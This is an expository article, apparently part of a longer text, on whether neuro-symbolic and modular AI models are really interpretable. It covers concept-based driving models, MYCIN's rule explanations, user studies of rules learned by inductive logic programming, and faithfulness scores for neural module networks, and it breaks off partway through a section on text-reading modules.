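# Interpretability of neuro-symbolic and modular AI models: which transparency gains are real and how they are tested

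## The claim that structure makes a model understandable

A neuro-symbolic model is an AI system that combines a neural network with explicit rules, logic or a program. Designers divide a modular model into parts, called modules, each with its own parameters or code and a defined place in the computation. The two types overlap, since a network joined to a set of rules has at least two parts. Neuro-symbolic systems range from image classifiers that must respect logical constraints to large language models whose output a proof assistant checks. Researchers build these systems partly so that they can learn from less data and keep their outputs within legal or physical limits. Researchers also hope to make the models interpretable, meaning that a person can understand how a model reached its answer.

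Suppose a car has to decide from a dashcam image whether to stop. An ordinary neural network, trained end to end, computes the decision from the pixels through many layers of arithmetic. Training adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of them, until its decisions match those given for a set of example images. The intermediate values have no assigned meanings. Someone who asks why the car stopped can get a map of the pixels that most influenced the decision, but the map may highlight half an intersection without showing whether the network reacted to the traffic light, a person at the kerb or the brake lights of the car in front.

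A neuro-symbolic model puts named steps between its input and its answer. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) works through a simplified version of a real driving dataset, BDD-OIA, with three named properties: green light, red light and pedestrian. Human-readable properties that a model predicts on the way to its answer are called *concepts*. The *concept extractor*, a neural network much like any other, predicts them from the image. In the example, it gives a red light a probability of 0.9, a pedestrian 0.2 and a green light 0.1. The *inference layer* then derives the final answer, or *label*, from the concepts. Here it applies a single rule: the car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light.

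One way to apply the rule to uncertain concepts is to go through every combination of them and add up the probabilities of the combinations that require a stop. With x for the image, c for a combination of concepts and y for the label:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over every c that gives y under the rule

If the concepts are independent, a red light without a pedestrian has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, both together have 0.18, and a pedestrian alone has 0.02. These add up to 0.92, so the car stops. The green light makes no difference because this rule does not mention it. A person who asks why it stopped can now get an answer in words: there was probably a red light, and the rule requires the car to stop at red lights.

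Prominent researchers present understandability as a main attraction of neuro-symbolic AI. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call neuro-symbolic methods the most promising path for applications that need "structured knowledge, explainability, and trustworthiness". Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*. They argue that symbolic representations let a system log the chain of reasoning behind each decision, "transforming the black box into a glass box", so that an auditor can reconstruct exactly which rules contributed to an outcome.

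d’Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, expects the field to deliver "safety via verifiable descriptions of network modules" and to earn users' trust through explainability. He has a somewhat different procedure in mind, a cycle in which developers extract rules from a partly trained network, reason about them formally and put the results back before training further. He also concedes that extracting knowledge from networks the size of a large language model is "a daunting task, if not impossible", and proposes to work on small parts of a network instead.

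Some people who worry about losing control of advanced AI hope that if engineers built a powerful system from parts they understood, they could inspect it before relying on it. One design that has attracted this hope, HOUDINI, searches for short programs that connect small trained networks using standard operations, such as applying a function to every item in a list. The networks stay opaque, but a person can read the program that connects them.

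### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument that structure brings understanding has four premises:

1. The parts have names that a person can read.
2. Each part does what its name says.
3. Nothing else passes between the parts.
4. A person can follow the whole.

If all four premises hold, someone who reads the concepts and the rule knows why the model gave its answer. The same premises apply to a modular model, with modules in place of concepts.

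The components of a model have readable names because its designers chose them. Whoever builds the driving model names one output of the extractor "red_light", and every log and diagram then shows that name. A designer can just as easily name a sub-network "count" even if it doesn't count anything.

The inference layer may also receive information beyond the named concepts, depending on how it is connected to the extractor. If the extractor passes three yes-or-no values to a fixed rule, the inference layer can receive only eight different inputs, each with a plain meaning. In many models, the extractor instead passes probabilities or longer strings of numbers, and the inference layer learns from data how to use them. The exact values can then carry information about the image that the concept's name does not cover, a problem known as leakage.

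Some designs let the label bypass the concepts. The Semantic Loss, a training method that Marconato and colleagues count among the four most studied in this area, can train a network that outputs concepts and label side by side. The rule is used only during training, as a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the total probability that the network gives to concept combinations consistent with the rule and the correct label. In the driving example, the penalty is −ln 0.92, or about 0.08, if stopping was correct, and −ln 0.08, or about 2.5, if going was correct. After training, the network predicts the label directly from the image, without applying the rule. Someone who inspects such a model sees "red light" next to "stop" and may well assume that one led to the other, although nothing in the network's structure makes the label depend on the concepts.

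A model's structure cannot guarantee that a part performs the function it is named for, or that a person can follow the whole model. What a part does depends on training, and whether the model can be followed depends on who is trying to follow it, so both need to be tested.

### Names and meanings

The worry about names predates most of these systems. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) criticized programmers for labeling parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". In a passage that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell later quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, he wrote that a researcher who names a program's main loop this way "is (until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and may mislead himself most of all. He recommended calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince someone that it implements some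 part of understanding. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) reports that Mitchell adopted McDermott's term for such names, "wishful mnemonics", and listed their lure among the persistent fallacies in thinking about AI.

McDermott's advice gives a practical test for the driving model. If we rename "red_light" to G0034 and "pedestrian" to G0035, the rule becomes "stop if, and only if, G0034 or G0035". The probability of stopping is still 0.92 and the car behaves exactly as before, because the names had no part in the computation. To justify the name "red light", a researcher would have to show, on images where people have marked any red lights, that G0034 is high when there is a red light and low when there isn't.

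Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, posed a more general form of the problem in 1990. A purely symbolic program manipulates tokens according to their shapes, and the meaning of the tokens comes from the people who read them. Harnad compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more entries. He called what such a program lacks *symbol grounding*. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes the problem as explaining how an AI system's representations could have meaning that doesn't depend on outside interpreters. In work on neuro-symbolic models, *grounding* has a more practical sense, the link between a symbol inside the model and the thing in the world it is supposed to stand for.

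Harnad aimed his criticism at symbolic AI alone, and he thought the grounding problem could be solved. He proposed a hybrid system in which symbols rest on nonsymbolic representations that connect them to sensory input, and he suggested neural networks as a way to learn those connections. The concept extractor in a neuro-symbolic model is a device of this kind, but including one does not by itself show that the model has solved the grounding problem.

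In a neuro-symbolic model, the symbol "red_light" has some link to camera images, which it would not have in a purely symbolic program. Training determines what that link is, and developers mostly train these models only on labels for the final output, because paying people to mark every red light and pedestrian is expensive. Marconato and colleagues point out that an extractor that outputs "red_light" for pedestrians as well as for red lights produces the same stops as a correct one. They call a wrong grounding that still yields correct labels a *reasoning shortcut*. They explain that people tend not to suspect one because, in ordinary logic programming, the person who writes the rules also decides what the symbols stand for, and readers expect the same of a system in which nobody has decided this.

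### Whether understanding adds up

Even if every part matches its name and nothing else passes between the parts, a person may not be able to follow the whole. An objection from 2022, familiar in AI-safety circles, uses ordinary computers as an example. An engineer can understand how a transistor works, how transistors make up a processor, how a compiler turns Python code into instructions for that processor, and how to write and train a neural network in Python. The engineer then understands each piece and how the pieces connect, but still doesn't understand what goes on inside the trained network. Oversight has the same difficulty, because a person could watch one logic gate throughout the run of a malicious program and see nothing wrong.

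The best reply accepts that clear parts can form an unclear whole, but argues that engineers only need to be able to choose assemblies that are clear, as they seem to do routinely with very large machines and programs. On this view, understanding depends mostly on the interfaces between parts. The fewer unexpected ways the parts can affect one another, the more of them an engineer can combine and still understand the whole. Sceptics answer that people understand large engineered systems less well than this suggests, often well enough to run them but not to give solid guarantees about them.

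For the driving model, the reply looks right. Its concepts, unlike transistors, have names that match the questions a person would ask, and the rule fits on one line. But the concept extractor is still an ordinary neural network, so the explanation starts at "red light, 0.9", and how the model got from pixels to 0.9 is as obscure as in any other model. The rule also becomes harder to check as concepts are added, because three yes-or-no concepts have eight combinations and twenty have more than a million. A rule over twenty concepts may still be easy to read, but nobody will check it by going through every case.

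*Symbols and Neurons*, a systematic review from July 2026 by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, supports the point about size. It covers 273 studies, published between January 2017 and June 2025, that use rules, logic or programs to explain or constrain deep networks. The three researchers warn that symbolic form alone does not make a model interpretable. How well people understand a set of rules also depends on their logical form, their number and length, and how the designer groups and names them. The researchers note that a decision tree ten levels deep is transparent in the technical sense but can still overwhelm a layperson.

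### Obeying rules, explaining the computation, helping a person

Writers on neuro-symbolic models often credit them with three merits together: outputs that obey the rules, explanations that accurately reflect the computation, and explanations that help people. A model can have any one of these without the others, and each needs different evidence.

Rule-following is the benefit that architecture can come closest to guaranteeing, though designs differ in how close they come. DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, sums over concept combinations as in the calculation above, so a label that contradicts the rule gets a probability of exactly zero. Abductive learning also applies the rule at run time. During training, it works backwards from the correct label to the nearest combination of concepts that the rule allows, then trains the extractor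 to predict that combination. Marconato and colleagues conclude that both designs exclude rule-breaking outputs. The Semantic Loss guarantees this only if the penalty falls to exactly zero in training, and even then the property may not carry over to new images. Logic Tensor Networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, fall in between because they apply the rule at run time but can still produce inconsistent outputs.

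Even the strict guarantee covers less than it seems to, because it relates the label to the concepts the model predicted and not to what is on the road. The model still complies with its rule if the extractor misses a pedestrian and the car drives on.

An explanation is faithful if it describes the steps that produced the answer. Guo and colleagues make this a condition of transparency. They criticise LIME and SHAP for not meeting it, since these tools explain a prediction by fitting a simpler model around it, and that model may work differently inside. A log of the rules that DeepProbLog applied is more faithful, at least for the steps after the network predicts the concepts. For a network trained with the Semantic Loss, the same kind of log would list rules that the network did not apply to reach its answer. Stan and colleagues make a similar point about training with logical constraints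 in general, which they say "certifies compliance rather than revealing internal causal mechanisms".

Rules extracted from a trained network need a separate check. The standard measure is fidelity, which d'Avila Garcez describes as how well the symbolic description approximates the network. High fidelity is useful, but rules could match a network's outputs almost everywhere while the network reached them by other means. Even a faithful explanation can be poorly grounded, meaning that its symbols don't match what they name in the world. "The car stopped because red_light was high" can accurately report the computation even if the camera was seeing a pedestrian.

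Whether an explanation helps depends on how people respond to it. Stan and colleagues cite 2021 experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, with 3,800 participants, in which people who could see how a transparent model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its sizable mistakes. Too much information seems to have been the cause. The models really were transparent, so the result counts against assuming that people will catch a model's errors because they can inspect it.

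Such experiments are uncommon in the literature on symbolic explanation. Stan and colleagues describe studies with human subjects as "scarce" across the 273 papers they reviewed. Researchers do evaluate faithfulness, but their methods vary so much that results are hard to compare, so Stan and colleagues recommend reporting faithfulness alongside accuracy. They also recommend user studies, or trials designed around auditors' work, wherever the stakes are high.

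## Purely symbolic rules: MYCIN and inductive logic programming

In the driving example, a neural network converted the camera image into the rule's input, so "red light" could mean something other than a red light. Some older AI systems contain no neural network. People choose and define the basic symbols and type in the facts. These systems are a good place to test the last of the four premises, that a person can follow the whole system, because it is the main one still in doubt.

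### MYCIN and its explanations

MYCIN was a medical expert system, a program that applies rules supplied by human experts. Researchers at Stanford University built it in the 1970s to advise doctors on which bacteria were causing an infection and which drugs to give. They wanted it to explain its actions partly so that people would use it. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that both experts and non-experts are more likely to accept such a program if it can do so.

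One of MYCIN's rules, number 543, runs roughly as follows:

*If* the patient has meningitis, the evidence so far is only circumstantial, the infection is bacterial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids, *then* there is some evidence for three kinds of bacteria, including *E. coli* (0.4) and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2).

The numbers are certainty factors, which grade how strongly the rule supports each conclusion.

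MYCIN applied its rules backwards, starting from what it had to find out. To identify the bacteria, it tried every rule that drew a conclusion about them, including Rule 543. That rule depends on whether the patient is taking corticosteroids, so finding this out became the next goal. Under Rule 395, a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids. Under Rule 343, a patient who is not a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences against infection) is not immunosuppressed. So MYCIN asked the doctor whether the patient, J. Smith, was a compromised host.

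A doctor who couldn't see the point of a question from MYCIN could type WHY. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) reproduces a session in which the first WHY displayed Rule 343 and the goal it served. A second WHY displayed Rule 395, and a third displayed Rule 543 and the conditions that MYCIN had already established. The doctor then answered no. After the consultation, the doctor could also ask HOW MYCIN had concluded that the patient had not received steroids, and the program listed Rule 395 and the question that had led to the conclusion.

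These explanations were faithful because MYCIN printed the rules it had used to reach its answer. The symbols in those rules also had agreed medical meanings.

### What the rules left out

William Clancey, a computer scientist on the project, built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. He assumed that rules taken from experts would be good teaching material, and was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help students.

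Clancey's best-known example is a rule that anyone can read: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The reason for the rule is that the drug settles in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. MYCIN didn't contain this reason, so users couldn't get it by asking WHY, however many times they asked. Without the reason, a student can't judge when to break the rule, as a doctor might for a child with a life-threatening infection that no other drug will treat. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalls that he joined the project in January 1975 and by April had written an essay on why this rule was so difficult to understand.

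Rule 543 has a similar gap. It goes straight from steroids to bacteria, without stating that steroids weaken the immune response, which lets bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body cause an infection. Some rules need no such background, such as the rule that a male patient is not pregnant, which can be explained as common knowledge. Clancey found that causal rules were the hard ones to explain, because explaining them requires an account of the disease. Even the certainty factors in those rules were ambiguous, because they generally combined how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider it when choosing a treatment. A reader who saw 0.4 could not separate the two.

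The rules also left out the strategy of diagnosis. Rule 543 lists meningitis before bacterial infection, so MYCIN established meningitis first. The experts who wrote the rules often had good reasons for such an order, but they did not record those reasons. The order in which MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal was arbitrary, because it followed the rule numbers, which reflected when people had entered the rules. If MYCIN reached Rule 535, which concerns alcoholism, before Rule 543, it would ask about alcohol before steroids. A student who took the sequence of questions as a model of medical reasoning would partly be learning the order in which the rules were entered.

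Clancey proposed storing the missing knowledge next to the rules: the strategy for ordering questions, the classification of diseases and risk factors that the strategy relies on, and the causal support for each rule. But when he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or came up with reasons slowly and tentatively. By 1993 Clancey also thought less of the justifications, calling them "post-hoc design rationales" that help later readers see why someone wrote a rule but do not prove it correct.

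MYCIN suggests that "a person can follow the whole" is too vague a standard. Clancey's analysis of the rules showed that a student could follow every step of a consultation, as a doctor could, without learning how to diagnose the next patient. To find out how much a set of rules helps people, researchers have to measure what people can do with it.

### Programs learned from examples

Most such measurements come from *inductive logic programming* (ILP), a kind of machine learning that produces rules in place of a network's numerical weights. *Inductive logic programming at 30*, a survey by Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues (2021), introduces it with a small puzzle. Given that "inductive" goes with "e", "logic" with "c" and "programming" with "g", find the general relation. The user also supplies background knowledge, in this case definitions of *head* (the first letter of a word), *tail* (everything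 after the first letter) and *empty*. From these an ILP system can learn a program of two rules. With more readable variable names, it looks like this, where ":-" means "if":

    f(Word, Letter) :- tail(Word, Rest), empty(Rest), head(Word, Letter).
    f(Word, Letter) :- tail(Word, Rest), f(Rest, Letter).

The first rule returns the only letter of a one-letter word. The second rule gives a longer word the same answer as that word without its first letter. For "logic", the second rule removes one letter at a time until only "c" remains, and then the first rule returns "c". The program works for words of any length, although the system learned it from only three examples.

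To find such a program, the system searches a very large number of candidates for one that fits all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. A recent system called Popper proposes a program, tests it on the examples and, if it fails, uses the result to rule out many others. For instance, if a program wrongly accepts a negative example, every more general program will too, so Popper discards all of those.

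Cropper and colleagues write that logic programs "can be easily read by humans" because logic resembles natural language. The last-letter program is a fair example, although the reader has to be comfortable with recursion, in which a definition refers to itself. Some ILP systems also invent predicates, which are helper relations that the user did not define. To drop the first four letters of a word, one system invents a helper called "inv1" that drops two letters, and applies it twice. Like "G0034", which McDermott wanted programmers to write in place of "UNDERSTAND", the name "inv1" doesn't describe what the helper does, so the reader has to work it out.

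### A test for readable rules

In 1988 Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning systems. The weak criterion requires a system's predictions to improve as it receives more data. The strong criterion also requires the system to express what it has learned in symbols. The ultra-strong criterion further requires it to teach what it has learned to a person, who must then perform better than someone who has studied only the training data.

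ILP systems meet the strong criterion by design. The ultra-strong one went untested for three decades, according to Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, because nobody had a workable measure of whether people understood a program. They took theirs from school reading tests, in which a pupil reads a passage and then answers questions about it. They define the comprehensibility of a program as the average accuracy with which people can classify new cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. Later studies define the effect of an explanation as a difference:

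effect = average score with the explanation − average score without it

The explanation is beneficial if the difference is positive and harmful if it is negative. The calculation does not include whether people like the explanation or feel that they understand it.

Muggleton and colleagues tried this on 43 cognitive-science students at the University of Osnabrück, who all knew logic and Prolog, the language the rules were written in, well. The researchers invented a chemistry problem whose hidden concept, "exothermic", had the same logical structure as "grandparent". An ILP system called Metagol learned the concept from examples as a set of four rules.

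In one group, 22 students first saw only the examples. Thirteen tried to state the rules themselves, and one succeeded. The other 21 then averaged 1.76 out of 7 on a test with new cases. After seeing Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24 on an equivalent test. A second group of 21 students saw the rules from the start and averaged 4.33.

The second group took the test only once, so practice cannot explain why it scored so much higher than the first group did on its first attempt. Muggleton and colleagues call the result the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. The size of the gain is harder to interpret. Five of the seven questions were yes-or-no, so guessing at those alone would have earned 2.5 points on average. A score of 1.76 suggests that many students left questions blank or answered "don't know", and that some of the gain came from having a basis for answering at all.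 The result also shows only that people who can read Prolog could apply rules they could not have found themselves, and only for a concept that takes four rules to state.

In a companion experiment on what makes a program hard to read, 78 students were given programs that defined four family relations, each named only "p", and answered seven questions about each relation. Students who recognised the relation scored higher. For "ancestor", those who named it correctly averaged 5.75, against 3.08 for those who named it wrongly. This doesn't prove that recognising the relation improved their answers, because students who are good at one task may also be good at the other. Asking students to name the relation first also did not raise their scores.

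A definition's length was a poor guide to how hard it was to identify. The definition of "ancestor" is short but recursive, and fewer than half of the students identified it. "Great-grandparent" takes eight rules, or three with a helper predicate, "p", that means "parent". The shorter version raised scores only in the hardest condition, in which the students saw meaningless names throughout and had to answer before thinking about what "p" meant. That gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05).

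### When explanations do harm

Two years later, several of the same researchers found that learned rules could also make people perform worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people the Island Game, which is noughts and crosses in disguise. Players take turns to occupy nine territories, which are spread over three islands and marked with symbols for resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The researchers disguised the game because explanations had no consistent effect in three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, which they thought the adults already knew too well.

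An ILP system learned how to win in one, two or three moves. Its rules rely on the idea of a pair, which is two of the three territories needed for a win with the third still free. In plain words, the strategies are:

- **One move:** complete a set of three.
- **Two moves:** make a move that leaves you with exactly two pairs and your opponent with none.
- **Three moves:** make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that once your opponent has blocked it you can win in two.

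The main sample was 90 online crowdworkers. The researchers analysed the 58 whose initial scores were close to average, 29 in each of two groups. Everyone chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more and then chose moves in 15 final positions. During training, both groups were told which moves were correct, and one group also received text and pictures, based on the learned rules, that explained why a move was right or wrong.

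People who had received explanations did better on two-move wins than those who had not (p = 0.028). The groups did not differ on one-move wins. On three-move wins, the groups started out equal, but the group with explanations then got worse (p = 0.005). The final positions were rotated and mirrored versions of the initial ones, so even the benefit on two-move wins is evidence of learning only within a narrow range.

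Ai and colleagues account for this pattern with a *cognitive window*, which sets two limits on a useful explanation. The first concerns taking the rule in. They picture a learner as searching through all the programs that could be built from the available parts. With *t* rule templates, *q* predicates and at most *j* conditions per rule, they put the number of possible programs with *n* rules at

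tⁿ × q⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

The Island Game has four templates, two predicates and at most two conditions per rule, so there are 32ⁿ possible programs with n rules. From people's written descriptions of their own strategies, the researchers estimated that crowdworkers could cope with two rules, or about a thousand possible programs, and students with four, or about a million. The three-move strategy takes seven rules, or about 34 billion possible programs. On this account, people who study a rule beyond their limit learn only part of it and then make mistakes when they apply it.

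The second limit is the mental effort of applying the rule. The researchers measure this effort by adding up the symbols a person must keep in mind, and they predict that a rule can help only if the total is lower than for working out the answer directly. An explanation of a one-move win saves no effort, because the player can simply look for the winning territory. In a two-move win, counting pairs saves effort because the player doesn't have to imagine the opponent's replies.

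The account fits the results, but its limits of two and four rules come from the same experiment they are meant to explain. A stricter test would set the limits first and then predict which explanations fail. The student sample adds little evidence because the performance analysis included only nine students, two of them without explanations.

### Teaching in smaller steps

Teaching the seven rules in parts might help if they are too many to absorb at once. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tried this with merge sort, which sorts a list by merging short sorted lists into longer ones. Participants arranged fruit by weight, using a scale that compared two pieces at a time. Some learned to merge two sorted rows before they practised sorting, and others did the reverse. Half of each group also received explanations of merging, based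 on a program that an ILP system had learned.

The researchers recruited 124 crowdworkers and analysed the 79 with middling scores on a reasoning test. People who learned merging first were better at sorting (p = 0.001), but the explanations had no significant effect on either task. The benefit of this order is uncertain because everyone took the sorting test last. People who had learned merging first took it right after practising sorting, while the others had worked on merging in between. The researchers acknowledge that they could not fully exclude such recency effects.

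They do see a benefit of explanations in how people sorted, based on matching each person's comparisons to known sorting algorithms. Among the 20 people who learned merging first and received explanations, the number who used something like quicksort, an efficient method, rose from 7 in training to 13 in the test, and those answers scored higher than the group's other answers. But the people who had neither explanations nor the favourable order moved towards insertion sort, a simpler method, and their insertion-sort answers also scored higher than their other answers, so a shift towards a strategy that works can evidently happen without explanations.

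### Explanations written by language models

Researchers had prepared the explanations for the game and the sorting task with handmade templates, which takes expert effort for every new subject. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, had large language models write them. The task was to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit. Participants chose which test to perform first, and the best choice splits the possible faults as evenly as possible. Each answer earned points for the information that the test would provide. If a share *s* of the possible faults lies on the smaller side of the split, the information in bits is

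H(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂ (1 − s)

An even split yields 1 bit, and a test that separates one gate from seven others yields about 0.54.

An ILP system learned the strategy as five short programs. Two language models that specialise in code described the programs in plain English, and a third model, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, combined the descriptions into an explanation. DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini scored the explanations, so only o3-mini had no part in writing them. Human experts then made the final choice from the top-scoring quarter.

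The researchers recruited 150 people online and analysed data from 144. Of these, 40 learned without explanations, 62 received the language models' explanations and 42 received short texts by human experts. All trained on circuits and then solved 15 problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of problem (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41). In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, those with expert texts did better than both other groups on circuits. Because the researchers looked at this subgroup only after the main comparison had shown no significant difference, the result would need to be confirmed in another trial.

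The expert's text is much shorter than the language model's. In three sentences, the expert advises comparing the two groups of gates that each test creates and picking the test whose smaller group is largest. The language model's version introduces a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder" before giving five numbered steps. Ai and colleagues blame this complexity for the lack of benefit.

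Errors in the language model's text may also have affected the result. To divide up the gates, the expert text groups those whose power can reach the bulb only through the test point, while the language model's text groups those that receive power only from the test point. Both descriptions give the same split in a simple chain. Where two branches meet before the bulb, the splits differ, and the model's version lists sound gates as possibly faulty. The trial therefore can't show whether an equally long but correct explanation would have helped.

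Ratings from the language models used as judges did not reveal any of these problems. The models rated explanations from the new method above the handmade templates from the game and sorting studies, including the game templates that had helped people with two-move wins. Two of the three judges also gave high marks to an explanation whose method fails for many circuits. A high rating from a language model is therefore poor evidence that an explanation will help people learn.

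## Neural module networks: checking each module against its name

In MYCIN and the learned logic programs, people defined the basic symbols. A *neural module network* also runs a readable program, but most of the program's operations are small neural networks, called modules, that have to learn their jobs. Each module has a name, such as *find* or *count*. Neural module networks therefore test the second premise, that each part does what its name describes.

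*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design to answer questions about images. The system parses a question, chooses modules to match the parse and connects them into a network for that question. The network for "What colour is the truck?" needs one module that locates trucks and another that names colours, and the network for "Where is the truck?" reuses the first. All the modules are trained together, using only images, questions and correct answers.

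Andreas and colleagues call the module names "a notational convenience". The module labelled "cat" does not recognise cats at first, but they expected it to learn to do so during training. As evidence, they tested the network on simple coloured shapes, where it answered 90.6% of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 65.3% for a more conventional network. They also inspected sample outputs, in which the colour detectors behaved as expected. A successor, *Learning to Reason* (2017), likewise names each module partly for its "potential functionality".

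### From a sentence to a program

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, explain the design with the sentence "All the dogs are black", which the network must judge true or false. The program is:

    equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

Suppose the image shows a black dog and a brown dog. An object detector first proposes 36 rectangular boxes that may contain objects. The modules should then work as follows:

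1. *find[dogs]* gives each box a probability, which should be high for both dogs and low for everything else.
2. *filter[black]* multiplies those probabilities by a score for "black", so that only the black dog keeps a high one.
3. *count* turns each set of probabilities into a number, 2 for the dogs and 1 for the black dogs.
4. *equal* compares the numbers. They differ, so the sentence is false.

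The *equal* module is fixed arithmetic, whereas *find* and *filter* have to learn from data, as do most versions of *count*.

### How *find* can take over *filter*'s job

A simpler sentence, "There is one black dog", shows what can go wrong. Two divisions of labour give the same answer for the same image:

| | *find[dogs]* selects | *filter[black]* keeps | *count* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | both dogs | the black dog | 1 |
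| Collapsed | the black dog | the black dog | 1 |

Training adjusts the modules to reduce the error in the final answer. Both rows give the correct answer, so training does not favor the first. The collapsed version may even be easier to learn. The modules receive their words from LXMERT, a network that processes the whole sentence together with the image, so the numbers that represent "dogs" can already include the fact that the dogs are black. *Find* can then select only the black dogs, which leaves nothing for *filter* to remove.

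The sentence "All the dogs are black" should expose the collapse. If *find* returned only the black dog, both counts would be 1 and the network would wrongly answer "true". Yet Subramanian and colleagues show a basic network that misses one of two dogs and still correctly answers "false". Some other part must be compensating for the error. The counter is a likely candidate, because its most flexible form also receives visual information about the boxes and can adjust the count.

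### Scoring the modules

Earlier researchers had mostly judged modules by looking at a few examples. Subramanian and colleagues proposed measuring *module-wise faithfulness*, or how well each module's output matches the output expected from its name and place in the program. They used NLVR2, a dataset of sentences that are true or false of a pair of photographs. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that the *find* and *filter* modules and two modules for relations between objects should select. The researchers also supplied the correct program for every sentence, so that parsing errors would not count against the modules.

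A module selects a box if it gives the box a probability above 0.5. A selected box matches a hand-drawn one if the area they share is more than half of the total area they cover. The scores are:

precision = selected boxes that match a hand-drawn box ÷ all selected boxes

recall = hand-drawn boxes that a selected box matches ÷ all hand-drawn boxes

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

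Suppose an expert draws boxes around two dogs, and *find* selects three boxes around the black dog and one around a sofa. Precision is 3/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.6. The researchers calculated F1 for each example and averaged the results. Perfect modules could reach only 0.89, because the object detector sometimes proposes no suitable box.

| Version of the network | Accuracy | Overall F1 | *find* | *filter* |
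|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Counter that adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Counter that allows for overlap | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| The same, with words stripped of context | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| The same, with supervised modules | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| The same, with both | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Ceiling | – | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

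The most accurate module network was also the least faithful. Its accuracy was close to the 71.7% that LXMERT reached without modules, but anyone reading its program to understand it would have been wrong about most of the intermediate steps. In one example, it correctly counted three objects even though *find* had assigned meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes.

### Three repairs

The first repair was to take the image away from the counter. The flexible counter weights the visual features of each box by the box's probability, adds them up and passes the total through a small network. It can learn to recognise objects itself, so *find* and *filter* get little useful correction when they are wrong. The simplest alternative just adds up the probabilities:

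count = p₁ + p₂ + … + p₃₆

This counter is right only if the earlier modules select the right boxes, so training corrects those modules when the count is wrong. But it counts a dog twice if two boxes surround it, and twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to a count of one dog. A third counter, with fewer than 300 parameters, learns to discount overlapping and improbable boxes. It still has no access to the image, and it recovered 1.2 of the 2.8 percentage points of accuracy lost with the simple sum.

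For the second repair, the researchers blanked out every word a module was not supposed to use before LXMERT processed the sentence, so *find[dogs]* could no longer pick up "black". In one case, *find[llamas]* had selected no llamas, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and no llama in the picture was eating. With the other words blanked out, it found the llamas. Without the third repair, this one lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

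For the third repair, the researchers trained *find* and *filter* in advance on their own task, using questions such as "Are there any red cars?" from GQA, another dataset in which people had already marked the objects. An extra penalty trained the modules to give high probabilities to boxes that closely fitted the right objects and low probabilities to the others. This raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.36 without reducing accuracy.

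With all three repairs, F1 rose from 0.11 to 0.47 (p < 0.001) and accuracy fell by 2.5 points. The gain in F1 is large compared with the loss in accuracy, but 0.47 is only about half of the ceiling. Scores for individual objects also varied widely around this average. *Find* scored 0.71 for dogs, which are common in NLVR2, but 0.29 for barbells and 0.05 for safety pins. A user who had checked the module only on dogs would know little about how it handles safety pins.

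Supervision also requires knowing what each module should output. *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2023) describes a training method that first gives modules the correct intermediate results, then gradually replaces these with the modules' own outputs. It notes that correct results are not available for every module. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review, describes the resulting trade-off between restricting what modules can learn and paying for more annotation.

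### Modules that read text

Subramanian and colleagues ran a parallel test on DROP, a dataset of questions about passages such as football reports. To find the longest touchdown, the program is *find-max-num(find[touchdown])*. Here *find* should select every touchdown in the passage, and *find-max-num* should pick the longest. Each module divides a total probability of 1 among its options, which for *find* are the words of the passage. The researchers marked the correct passages of text for every module in 215 questions and scored the modules with a form of cross-entropy:

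score = −Σ ln(probability given to a marked passage), summed over all marked passages

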